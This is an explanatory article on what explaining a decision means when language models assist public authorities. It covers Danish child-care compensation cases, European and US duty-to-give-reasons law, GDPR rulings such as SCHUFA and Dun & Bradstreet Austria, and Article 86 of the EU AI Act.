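# Acceptable explanations of automated decisions in public administration, and the choice of language model

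## What does it mean to explain a decision that a language model helped to make?

A public authority that decides about a person's benefits, taxes or permits must usually state the facts and the law behind its decision. Lawyers call this the duty to give reasons. It developed around human officials, and one of its main purposes is contestability, meaning that a person who knows why the authority refused can challenge the refusal and have it corrected. Authorities have begun to use language models in this work. These programs learn statistical patterns from large quantities of text and use them to sort, search or write, and even experts cannot fully follow how they get from input to output. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain*, a research project with partners in the tax and social authorities of Norway and Denmark, starts from this conflict. Its position is that an authority can use a technology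 consistently with the rule of law only if the technology supports the duty to give reasons. Whether a system meets that condition depends on what "explanation" means, and people in this field use the word in at least three ways.

### Administrative decisions and decision support

An administrative decision is a binding decision on what a particular citizen may have or must do. Building permits, tax assessments and refusals of benefits are all administrative decisions. General advice on an authority's website is not one, because it binds nobody. Küçüksu and Olsen's *AI i den offentlige sektor* describes administrative law as the body of rules for such decisions.

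People who disagree with a decision can usually take it to an appeal body and then to a court. In Denmark, complaints about municipal decisions on social benefits and employment go to Ankestyrelsen, the national appeals board. In 2024 Ankestyrelsen settled just under 20,000 such cases. It examined a little over 17,000 of them on their merits, and in 31 percent of those it changed, annulled or sent back the decision. A complaint therefore has a real chance of success, though the figure covers only appealed decisions and doesn't measure how often municipalities err overall.

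Computers have made some administrative decisions for years. Danish authorities assess wage earners' income tax and award student grants with rule-based programs. Programmers have written out every condition in these programs, and anyone with access can follow the steps. *Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller*, the report of the Danish research project LEGALESE (2020–2024), gives these as examples of full automation that works. It also lists the tax authority's debt collection system and the automated valuation of property as failures, both in fields with more complicated law.

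A decision is solely automated when no human takes a meaningful part in it. In decision support, a system informs or drafts a decision that an official then makes and answers for. In Danish employment services, caseworkers may use AI to summarize files, profile citizens and suggest measures, but AI may not make the decision, according to *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation by KL, the association of Danish municipalities. If an official approves every suggestion unread, however, the process is decision support only formally. Küçüksu and Olsen point to a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that extends the rules on automated decisions to cases where the machine's output is decisive.

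### Kinds of language model

A language model handles text as numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then passes them through a long series of calculations. The outcome depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training.

Small language models are mostly used to analyse text. The best-known example is BERT, which Google published in 2018. It turns a passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a short calculation can then turn that vector into a category ("complete application", "documents missing") or a score. Software can also compare two passages by the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**, using cos θ = **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). A value near 1 means that the model represents the passages as very similar.

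Large generative models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also write text. ChatGPT made them familiar after its release in November 2022. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, hundreds of times for a one-page letter. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same case file can produce two different letters.

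Whether a model is hosted or open-weight does not depend on its size. A hosted model runs on a supplier's computers. The authority sends text over the internet and receives an answer, while the supplier keeps the parameters and can replace the model. With an open-weight model, the authority can download the parameters, run the model on its own machines and inspect it. BERT is open-weight, and so are some large generative models, including Meta's Llama family. The parameters are millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so the authority cannot understand the model just by reading them, but it can use them to run experiments on the inside of the model that a hosted service normally rules out.

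### A parent's application

*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019), a University of Copenhagen working paper that became a book chapter in 2021, uses one case as its running example. Parent A loses earnings by looking after a sick child at home and applies to the municipality for compensation. The municipality must decide whether the child has a "serious, chronic or long-term illness", in the chapter's English translation of the statute.

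The illness must be serious, and it must also be either chronic or long-term. The first comma in that translation, which is not in the Danish text, wrongly suggests that any one of the three is enough. An executive order of August 2025, the *Bekendtgørelse om tilskud til pasning af børn og unge med handicap* in Retsinformation, Denmark's official database of legislation, defines each word. An illness is serious if it has grave consequences in daily life, chronic if it will normally last several years from its onset, and long-term if it will normally last a year or more. A substantial and permanent impairment of the child's physical or mental functioning also qualifies. In either case, care at home must be a necessary consequence of the child's condition, and it must be most expedient for the mother or father to provide it.

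Two cases show how the test works. In one, parents applied because their child suffered from anxiety and refused to go to school. The municipality asked a doctor how long the problem would last, the doctor expected six to twelve months, and the municipality refused because the illness was not long-term. The appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, agreed when it reviewed the file for its *Juridisk serviceeftersyn om personkredsen for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste* (2025), a legal check of municipal practice on this question. In the other case, an appeal under an earlier version of the law, the board ruled against the mother of a premature baby. Premature babies run a higher risk of serious complications from infections, and it made sense to keep the child at home for some months, but the board found no serious chronic or long-term illness, and a risk of illness was not enough.

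So the decision depends on how the condition affects this child's day, and for how long, not on the diagnosis alone. Municipalities often get this wrong. In the 2025 check of 64 decisions from six municipalities, the board found legal defects in 27. Of the 64, 22 were full or partial refusals, the decisions that require written reasons, and 13 of those had defective reasons. The board warns against generalizing from such a small selection, but it recognizes the same problems from its appeal work.

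### Where a model could enter

One use of a language model is to search for similar cases. Caseworkers often look up earlier decisions to see how their authority has treated a comparable family. The LEGALESE researchers tried to automate this search at the appeals board, for Parent A's benefit and a related one that covers extra expenses. They took about 10,000 past decisions and used a version of BERT, which they had trained further on EU legal texts, to compute a vector for each past and new case. Software then showed the caseworker the closest matches. Four caseworkers tried it on 60 cases and found the matches more or less arbitrary.

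In the second round, the team replaced the language model with TF-IDF, an old and fully transparent method that treats two documents as similar when they share rare words. It usually weights a word by tf × log(N/df), where tf is how often the word occurs in the document, df is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the total number of documents. The results were clearly better, but the team had also removed some of the documents and stripped out place names, so TF-IDF may not explain all of the improvement. In a third round, a newer language model did about as well as TF-IDF. Neither found relevant cases consistently, and the good matches were mostly in cases that the caseworkers considered easy anyway.

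These models are old by today's standards, so the trial cannot show what current ones would achieve. But the LEGALESE report identifies a problem that will also affect any successor, which is that two texts can use very similar language and still differ on the point that matters in law.

A model could also score the application. A classifier trained on past files might estimate how likely Parent A is to meet the conditions, and the municipality could use the number to decide which files need a closer look. The Danish tax administration already uses AI to help allocate cases to manual handling, according to the tax ministry's *Skatteforvaltningens brug af kunstig intelligens*. The quality of the past files would be a concern, because in some of the approvals that the appeals board checked, the municipality had cited only the child's diagnosis. A classifier trained on such files could treat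 the diagnosis as the test for approval, even though it is not.

Finally, a generative model could draft the letter. The caseworker would give it the application, the medical statements and the relevant rules, and receive a complete, reasoned decision to correct and sign. *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser*, a memorandum from the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It, lists drafts of letters and decisions to citizens among the uses of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted service. Unlike a score or a list of old cases, a draft already looks like an explanation.

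### Three meanings of "explanation"

Suppose a classifier gives Parent A's application a low score, the municipality refuses it, and the parent asks why. An official could give three different answers, all true.

One kind of explanation is causal and describes how the system computed its output. For example, the words "expected to improve" in the doctor's statement lowered the score, and the application would have passed the threshold without them. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, uses "explanation" in this sense. It considers an explanation useful if it answers at least one of these questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases end differently? The report argues that an investigator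 can often answer such questions by varying the input and observing the output, just as we can learn what swayed a person without tracing signals through their neurons.

The official could instead explain how the system works in general, by describing which data the developers trained it on, what it measures, and how the municipality uses the result. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this to explaining how to bake a cake without referring to any particular cake. The LEGALESE researchers found that they could offer little else for their search tool. They could describe how BERT processes language and which calculations produce a match, but they could not give a logical account of why the model matched a particular decision to a particular case.

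The remaining answer is a justification, meaning the reasons the decision is right under the applicable law and the facts of the case. For the child with anxiety, the justification would be that the parents do not qualify because the law requires an illness that will normally last a year or more, and the doctor expects this one to last six to twelve months. It would not include the score.

A decision can have a sound justification even if the model computed its score from something irrelevant, such as the name of the family's town. An accurate causal explanation can accompany an unlawful decision, and may reveal that it is unlawful. Olsen and colleagues hold that the duty to give reasons covers only justification, since authorities have never had to describe their caseworkers' brain activity. Other scholars think that a machine's involvement changes what the authority has to explain, and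 the disagreement depends partly on who is asking for the explanation.

### Who needs which explanation

Developers need causal explanations to find and fix faults. In the first LEGALESE trial, the caseworkers noticed that the matches often came from the same municipality as the new case. The municipality's name has no bearing on whether a child is seriously ill, so the team suspected a bias and removed place names from the old files. The legal reasons in a letter to a parent would not have revealed this pattern.

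Auditors, who may work for a data protection authority or inside the administration, look at many decisions together. They need the general description to know what the system should do, and records and statistics to check what it does. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, some kinds of discrimination become visible only in aggregate, so an explanation of a single case would not reveal them.

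Before making a decision, the caseworker reads the system's output and has to judge how far to rely on it. This was fairly simple with the search tool, because the caseworker could read the old decision and consider whether its reasoning applied to the new family. The LEGALESE researchers thought the tool defensible for that reason, even though nobody could explain why it had matched the two cases. A score alone gives the caseworker no such reasoning to read. In either case, the caseworker must still justify the decision, which takes a different explanation from the one used to judge the output.

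An appeal body or a court needs both the justification and the case file to test whether a decision is lawful. In one case from the 2025 check, a municipality turned down the parents of a girl with asthma and emotional difficulties, partly because she was ten and might outgrow both. From that reasoning and the file, the board could tell that the municipality had guessed how long her problems would last when it should have obtained medical information.

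The applicant needs to understand the outcome and decide whether to challenge it. If the letter to the parents of the anxious child says that the refusal rests on a forecast that the anxiety will last six to twelve months, they know that they can dispute the forecast and look for a medical opinion that it will last longer than a year.

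## What must the reasons for a public decision contain?

The duty to give reasons applies whether an official, a template or a language model produced the letter. The main European statutes on it date from the 1970s and 1980s, and they regulate the content of the reasons, not the tool used to write them. Several countries have since supplemented this duty with rules for automated decisions.

### The duty in European law

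The *Public Administration Act of Denmark* (1985), which Legislationline provides in English, covers the grounds for decisions in three short sections. Section 22 requires grounds for every written decision that does not go entirely in the person's favour. Under section 23, someone who receives a decision orally has fourteen days to ask for written grounds. Under section 24, the grounds must refer to the legal rules behind the decision and, if those rules leave the authority discretion, state the main considerations that determined how the authority used it. They must also, "if necessary", briefly state the facts that the authority considered most important. The authority may leave something out only to protect weightier interests, such as those of another private person.

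Ankestyrelsen's *At skrive en afgørelse* (2020), a handbook for municipal caseworkers, lists four purposes of the grounds for a decision. The grounds fully inform the citizen about the basis of the decision, help ensure that this basis is relevant and complete, help the citizen decide whether to complain, and allow the appeal body to judge whether to uphold the decision.

Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 similarly requires the essential factual and legal reasons, including the considerations behind any use of discretion. France has no general constitutional duty to give reasons, but a statute of 1979 and the later Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration require written reasons for many unfavourable decisions, including the considerations of law and fact.

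The United Kingdom has no general duty to give reasons either, but many specific statutes impose one, and courts derive others from the principle of fairness. When reasons are required, they must be "proper, adequate and intelligible". *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis's comparison of eleven legal systems published by the Italian Journal of Public Law in 2026, quotes this formula. In a 2017 planning case from Dover, the UK Supreme Court added that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on the procedure that led to the decision. The case did not involve a computer, but the principle fits automated decisions too.

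Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions and agencies to give reasons for their decisions, as part of the right to good administration. These legal systems therefore differ more on when an authority must give reasons than on what those reasons must contain.

### Reasons that arrive later

In the United States, courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and the managers of a utility company who had bought its shares during a reorganization. The Commission refused to let them convert these shares into shares of the new company, relying on principles from earlier court decisions. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The Commission's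 lawyers also argued that its experience as a regulator justified the refusal, but the Court would not accept this reason because the Commission had not relied on it when it decided. The Commission then reached the same result with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A person who wins under this rule may therefore get only a new decision with the same result.

The Supreme Court still applies the rule. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), it disregarded new reasons the department gave nine months after ending a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), it reversed an appeals court that had found legal errors in a banking regulator's reasoning but upheld the sanctions. State and local authorities, which handle many benefits, follow their own states' rules on this point.

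European systems are more divided, as an invented case from the 2026 comparison illustrates. A local authority refuses Ms Tramp a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. It cites the negative opinion of an AI program and adds only that the licence would be against the public interest. She goes to court, where the authority offers human reasons for the first time. Zußner and Wang (2026) cover Austria and China in *Case 2*, and other experts cover the EU and eight more countries. Their answers are lawyers' predictions rather than court rulings.

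The German experts think that the authority could supply missing reasons during the case, but only those on which it had actually based its decision. English courts usually accept later evidence that clarifies a decision but reject evidence that changes its basis. Since Ms Tramp's refusal contained almost nothing to clarify, the UK expert doubts that the late reasons would be accepted, though a pragmatic court might let the authority explain how the program had balanced the factors. A Dutch court would probably annul the refusal but could let its effects stand if the new reasons were sound, in which case Ms Tramp would win but still have no licence. In Austria the authority could not repair the defect, and the court itself would have to decide on the licence and give its own reasons.

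The US experts would not allow the authority to support the program's opinion with reasons devised for the trial. The comparison's concluding chapter, Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, describes US law as partly open to reasons given after the decision. This description is hard to reconcile with *Chenery*, at least for federal agencies.

### Seven criteria

These rules, and the practice around them, yield seven criteria for adequate reasons:

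1. Legal basis: the reasons identify the rule and the particular condition that decided the case.
2. Decisive facts: they state the facts on which the authority relied, and where it got them.
3. Link: they explain why those facts do or do not satisfy the condition.
4. Discretion: if the law left a choice, they state the main considerations behind it.
5. Truthfulness: they give the grounds on which the authority actually decided.
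6. Individual fit: they deal with this person's circumstances.
7. Intelligibility: the person can understand them without legal or technical training.

The Danish, German and French statutes all require the reasons to state the law and the facts, and the Danish and German ones expressly require the considerations behind any use of discretion. Ankestyrelsen's handbook describes the link between law and facts as the "concrete assessment", in which the caseworker compares the facts with the legal requirements. A letter can quote the right section and list accurate facts without explaining how the section applies to them.

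Many courts distrust reasons given late because they may not be the true reasons for the decision. Danish law also requires an authority to state correctly the grounds for its decision. It is disputed whether this requirement extends to the workings of a model used in making the decision.

Authorities use standard phrases in large numbers of similar cases, and Danish law accepts them if the letter also refers to the specific circumstances of the case. According to Ankestyrelsen, the caseworker should respond to the citizen's arguments and explain why the authority gave no weight to information that the citizen considers important. To make the letter easier to understand, the handbook recommends putting the concrete assessment before the legal requirements, which many people find hard to follow, and the exact citations at the end.

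### Why discretion and high stakes call for more

If a benefit is available only for children under 18 and the child is 19, the rule and the date of birth are a complete explanation, because the reader can apply the rule and get the same result. When the law allows more than one outcome, the rule and the facts are not enough to explain why the authority chose this one. The explanation must also include what the authority weighed and what it considered most important. According to Ankestyrelsen's handbook, Danish social law never leaves a caseworker entirely free, since statutes, general principles and earlier practice determine which considerations count. An appeal body can check whether the caseworker used the right considerations only if the letter lists them.

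Higher stakes also raise the requirements, because a mistake does more harm. A parent who wrongly loses compensation for earnings may be unable to stay at home with a sick child. The handbook requires a more thorough investigation of the facts the more a decision intrudes on someone's life, and English courts also consider the interests at stake when they decide what reasons fairness requires. No statute specifies how many pages or which details this involves, so lawyers who accept all seven criteria can still disagree about whether a particular letter is detailed enough.

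### Two refusals of the same application

Consider again a parent who applies for compensation because a daughter with anxiety cannot go to school. Since January 2024 the rules have been in section 87 of Denmark's *Barnets lov*, the Children's Act, with the same substance as before, according to Ankestyrelsen's *Handicapsagsbarometret 2025* (2025). Both letters below are invented, and so are their facts. The first is deficient:

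> We have considered your application for compensation for loss of earnings. After an overall assessment, and in view of the result from our case system, we find that you do not meet the conditions in section 87 of the Children's Act. We therefore refuse your application.

The second follows the order in Ankestyrelsen's handbook:

> You are not entitled to compensation for loss of earnings, because we expect your daughter's anxiety to last less than a year. We rely on her doctor's statement of 3 March, which says that the anxiety began in January and will probably pass within six to nine months of starting. The school's report of 10 March describes a plan for her gradual return and contains nothing that contradicts the doctor. The law requires a serious illness that is also chronic or long-term. An illness is long-term if it will normally last a year or more, and chronic if it will normally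 last several years. Parents can also receive compensation if their child has a substantial and permanent impairment, but neither the doctor nor the school describes a permanent one. You wrote that your daughter cannot be alone and that you have had to reduce your working hours. We accept this, and that the anxiety severely affects her daily life. It does not change the result, because the law also requires the illness to last long enough. We decided the case under section 87 of the Children's Act and the executive order of August 2025 on support for the care of children and young people with disabilities. You can complain to us, in writing or by telephone, within four weeks of receiving this letter. We will then look at the case again. If we do not change the decision, we will send your complaint to Ankestyrelsen.

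| Criterion | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Partly met: cites the section but no particular condition | Met: the illness is neither long-term nor chronic, and there is no permanent impairment |
| Decisive facts | Not met | Met: the doctor's forecast and the school's report, with dates |
| Link | Not met | Met: six to nine months is less than a year |
| Discretion | Not met: "overall assessment" could cover anything | Not needed: the expected duration decides the case |
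| Truthfulness | Impossible to check: no ground to compare with the file | Met only if the caseworker really decided on this ground |
| Individual fit | Not met: the text would suit any applicant | Met: covers the daughter's situation and the parent's argument |
| Intelligibility | Not met: easy words, but no understandable reason | Met |

The second letter would need a fuller explanation if the municipality had refused because someone other than the parent could look after the girl. Whether care by a parent is most expedient is a matter of judgement, so the municipality would have to explain what it had weighed, perhaps how the girl reacts to unfamiliar adults and what other care was realistically available.

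Good wording also cannot make up for missing facts. In a 2022 study of how municipalities calculate this benefit, Ankestyrelsen found that 17 of 42 cases lacked essential information, so it could not tell whether the decisions were right. If the girl's file contained no medical forecast, a sentence about six to nine months would be false, even if it met all the other criteria.

### Statutes and rulings on automated decisions

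Ferrari Zumbini concludes from the national reports that nearly all the legal systems treat a decision as unlawful if it merely refers to a machine's output, so a letter like the first one would be inadequate in almost all of them. An administrative court in Naples held in 2022 that an authority cannot reduce transparency just because its procedure includes an algorithm. The systems differ on what an authority must disclose beyond ordinary reasons.

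France has the most detailed statutory list of what must be disclosed. A decision based on algorithmic processing must mention that fact. If the person asks, the authority must explain intelligibly how and how much the processing contributed to the decision, and disclose the data used and their source, the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting in the person's case, and the operations the system performed. The authority need not disclose protected secrets.

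On 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council, which checks statutes against the constitution, reviewed a new data protection law. It accepted solely automated administrative decisions on the condition that the authority controls the algorithm and changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to the person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

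Most language models do not change their parameters while in use, so the ban on self-revising algorithms would probably not cover them. The requirement to explain a decision in detail is harder to meet. The French list suits a scoring formula in which, for example, income counts for 40 percent and family size for 20 percent. A language model has no single parameter that gives the weight of, for example, a doctor's statement.

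Italy's rules on automation come largely from its highest administrative court, the Council of State, which decided several disputes in 2019 about software that assigned teachers to posts. In judgments 2270 (April) and 8472 (December), the court allowed authorities to use algorithms but required that the people affected be able to learn how the algorithms work, including the priorities in the decision procedure and the data selected as relevant. A technical formula must also come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it. The court also held that people have a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing, so a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. Law 132 of 2025 now restricts AI in public authorities to a supporting role and leaves a human solely responsible for the decision.

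In Spain the main dispute concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a non-profit, asked the ministry for information so it could examine how the program worked. In 2019 the national transparency council ordered the release of the technical specification and test results, but not of the source code, the program text that developers write. Two courts upheld the refusal to release the code. One of them, the National High Court, cited intellectual property and security in 2024, and argued that a program is only a tool and that the legality of the resulting decision is what matters. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and recognized Civio's right to the code.

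The ruling matters for public scrutiny, but it concerned access to information and did not settle what a refusal letter must contain. BOSCO checks fixed conditions, so an expert can compare its code with the statute line by line. The code that runs a language model would reveal far less, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters. The German experts on the kiosk case also doubt that source code would give a claimant or a judge reasons they could understand.

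Other countries limit what authorities may automate. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where the law leaves no discretion or margin of assessment. A German authority could therefore automate a check of an age limit, but not a judgement about which form of care suits a child best. Estonia is much keener on automation, but its courts have also considered its limits. In two forestry cases from 2022, the Tallinn Administrative Court accepted a system that only checked whether notifications met the rules and passed problematic ones to an official.

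Dutch courts have concentrated on the data. In 2017 the country's highest administrative court considered AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature areas. It held that the authority must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such a calculation fully, promptly and without waiting for a request. Under a ruling the next year, the authority must provide the data it entered for a particular decision along with that decision, but people who need standard data for their appeal, such as the complete dataset, have to ask for them. In Parent A's case, the municipality would have to disclose which medical statements and other details it gave the system, but not automatically the whole collection of past cases.

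Few countries attach different safeguards to different kinds of algorithm. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli compares the experts' answers about a restaurant owner who applies for pandemic support and gets an on-screen message that she does not qualify. Almost none of them thought the legal position would depend on whether fixed rules or machine learning produced the message. France is an exception because it restricts self-revising algorithms. So an authority cannot expect more lenient treatment just because its model is harder to explain than a rule-based program. However, Fink and Finck (2022), in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, find that the EU duty to give reasons leaves several points unclear when AI informs a decision.

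Exceptions for fraud control weaken many of the disclosure rules. French law lets authorities withhold an algorithm's source code if disclosure would hamper the prevention or investigation of offences, and De Bellis expects this to cover systems that detect tax and benefit fraud. In the Dutch case about SyRI, a system that flagged people as possible welfare fraudsters, the state argued that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against the legislation behind the system, though it did not order disclosure. It ruled this way because, without that information, it could not establish that the intrusion into private life was justified.

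Suppliers' trade secrets create a similar conflict. The Italian Council of State does not accept them as a reason to withhold information from the people affected, reasoning that a company that supplies software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require. The US experts on the kiosk case expect a private supplier's secrets to prevail in most disputes. But in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), a federal court in Idaho held that the state had violated applicants' constitutional right to due process by refusing access, on trade-secret grounds, to a program that calculated support for adults with developmental disabilities. The court required the state to give the applicants the proprietary information about the assessment tool and to make sure a human representative could help them challenge the result.

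## What do data protection and AI laws add when a machine is involved?

When a machine takes part in a decision, data protection and AI laws add rights to the ordinary duty to give reasons. Parent A may be able to ask how the system worked, have a human review the application, or learn what role the system played. Each right applies under its own conditions. The most developed one covers only solely automated decisions, while most of the uses of language models described so far are decision support.

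### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them, as the refusal of a social benefit does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French statute that barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing.

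Article 22 allows an organisation to automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. A municipality would normally need an authorising law, which must include suitable measures to protect the person. For contracts and consent, the GDPR itself requires at least that people can have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, lists the same safeguards for every case and adds an explanation of the decision.

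Parent A's application consists largely of information about a child's health, which triggers a further restriction. A solely automated decision may be based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and both grounds again require suitable safeguards.

Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes solely automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

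Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information that meant, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes courts that required little information. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the weights a system gives its factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In a German credit case, *SCHUFA*, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice wanted people to be given the reasons for their own result as well.

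### How much human involvement is enough?

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a public authority cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign every decision. The official's involvement must be meaningful, not a token review.

Regulators have enforced the article where humans played no part. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, mainly over software that blocked drivers' accounts. The software suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for poor customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French authority that had received the drivers' complaint. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful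 automated decision-making* also cites Article 13, because Uber had told drivers too little about the profiling. Because the regulator found no human involvement, its decision gives authorities little guidance on how much would be enough.

The Court of Justice came closer to that question in *SCHUFA*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to lenders. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor assessment. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information, and SCHUFA replied that its customers made the decisions. This could leave applicants without an explanation, because a lender usually cannot explain a score it has only bought. The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

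In Parent A's case, a supplier's score could therefore legally count as the decision, even though a caseworker signed the letter, if the caseworker relied strongly enough on the score. The ruling is harder to apply if the municipality runs the model itself, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. Even then, a municipality whose caseworkers follow nearly every score would probably fail the test in the guidelines.

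### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. It concerns a customer, CK, who wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, but in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score.

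CK had won but still had no explanation. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City Council of Vienna held that the agency had done enough without supplying any new information. She appealed to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which found clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score the agency had sent her suggested very good credit standing, while the actual profiling treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

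The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these details. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice interprets EU law for national courts but leaves them to decide the dispute.

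### What the organisation must explain

After examining the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h), the Court read it as a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for the person concerned. It reasoned that people cannot effectively exercise their rights to give their view on a solely automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court went further than the Amsterdam court, which had been satisfied with general weights.

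The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understandable form. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must also be able to understand how it used them. If the agency's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it had sent her, it had to explain the difference.

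Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the expert's list would therefore have fallen short, at least as an explanation for CK, and the Court did not adopt it. The Court added that another part of Article 15, the general right to see one's personal data, lets people check whether the data about them are correct.

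The Court also held that complex operations do not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain. A municipality that let a language model decide could not meet this duty by sending Parent A the model's parameters, or avoid it because nobody understands them.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, one that reflects what really produced the output, but the explanation must also be short and simple. An explanation of a rule-based program's decision can meet both requirements, since a sentence such as "your income was above the limit" is simple and exact. A short account of how a language model arrived at a score is always a simplification, and the Court gave no test for how accurate it has to be.

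The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The municipality might tell Parent A that the application would have passed the threshold if the doctor had expected the illness to last fifteen months instead of nine. The parent would then know which fact to dispute. If the explanation showed that a different home town would have changed the result, the parent would have grounds to argue that the decision was unlawful. The Court offered this as one option for the national court to consider in a credit case, not as a general approval of counterfactuals.

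### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information about themselves if access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. Trade secrets and other people's data still deserve protection, but protecting them must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information" to the person.

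The Court set out a procedure for such conflicts. An organisation that considers the information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the organisation, then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

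In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet knew its own formula and could give it to a judge. Authorities that buy their models may not be able to do this. A municipality that uses a hosted model, for example, may never have received the supplier's confidential information, so it cannot hand it over unless its contract gives it access.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that help public authorities assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. A classifier that scores applications like Parent A's would very probably fall under Annex III.

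Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

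The main elements of a decision will often be the facts and rules that a good refusal letter already contains, so the new requirement is to explain the system's role. On request, the municipality would have to tell Parent A that a classifier gave the application a low score, that the score led a caseworker to examine the medical evidence again, and what the caseworker then concluded. Article 86 does not expressly require the municipality to explain how the classifier computed the score. It is not yet clear whether courts will read that requirement into the words "clear and meaningful", as they did with similar words in the GDPR.

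The right in Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. If a decision is solely automated and the GDPR covers the explanation, Article 86 adds little. This exception covers only EU law, so a municipality cannot refuse an explanation merely because Danish law already requires reasons. Member states can also make exceptions in national law, if these comply with EU law.

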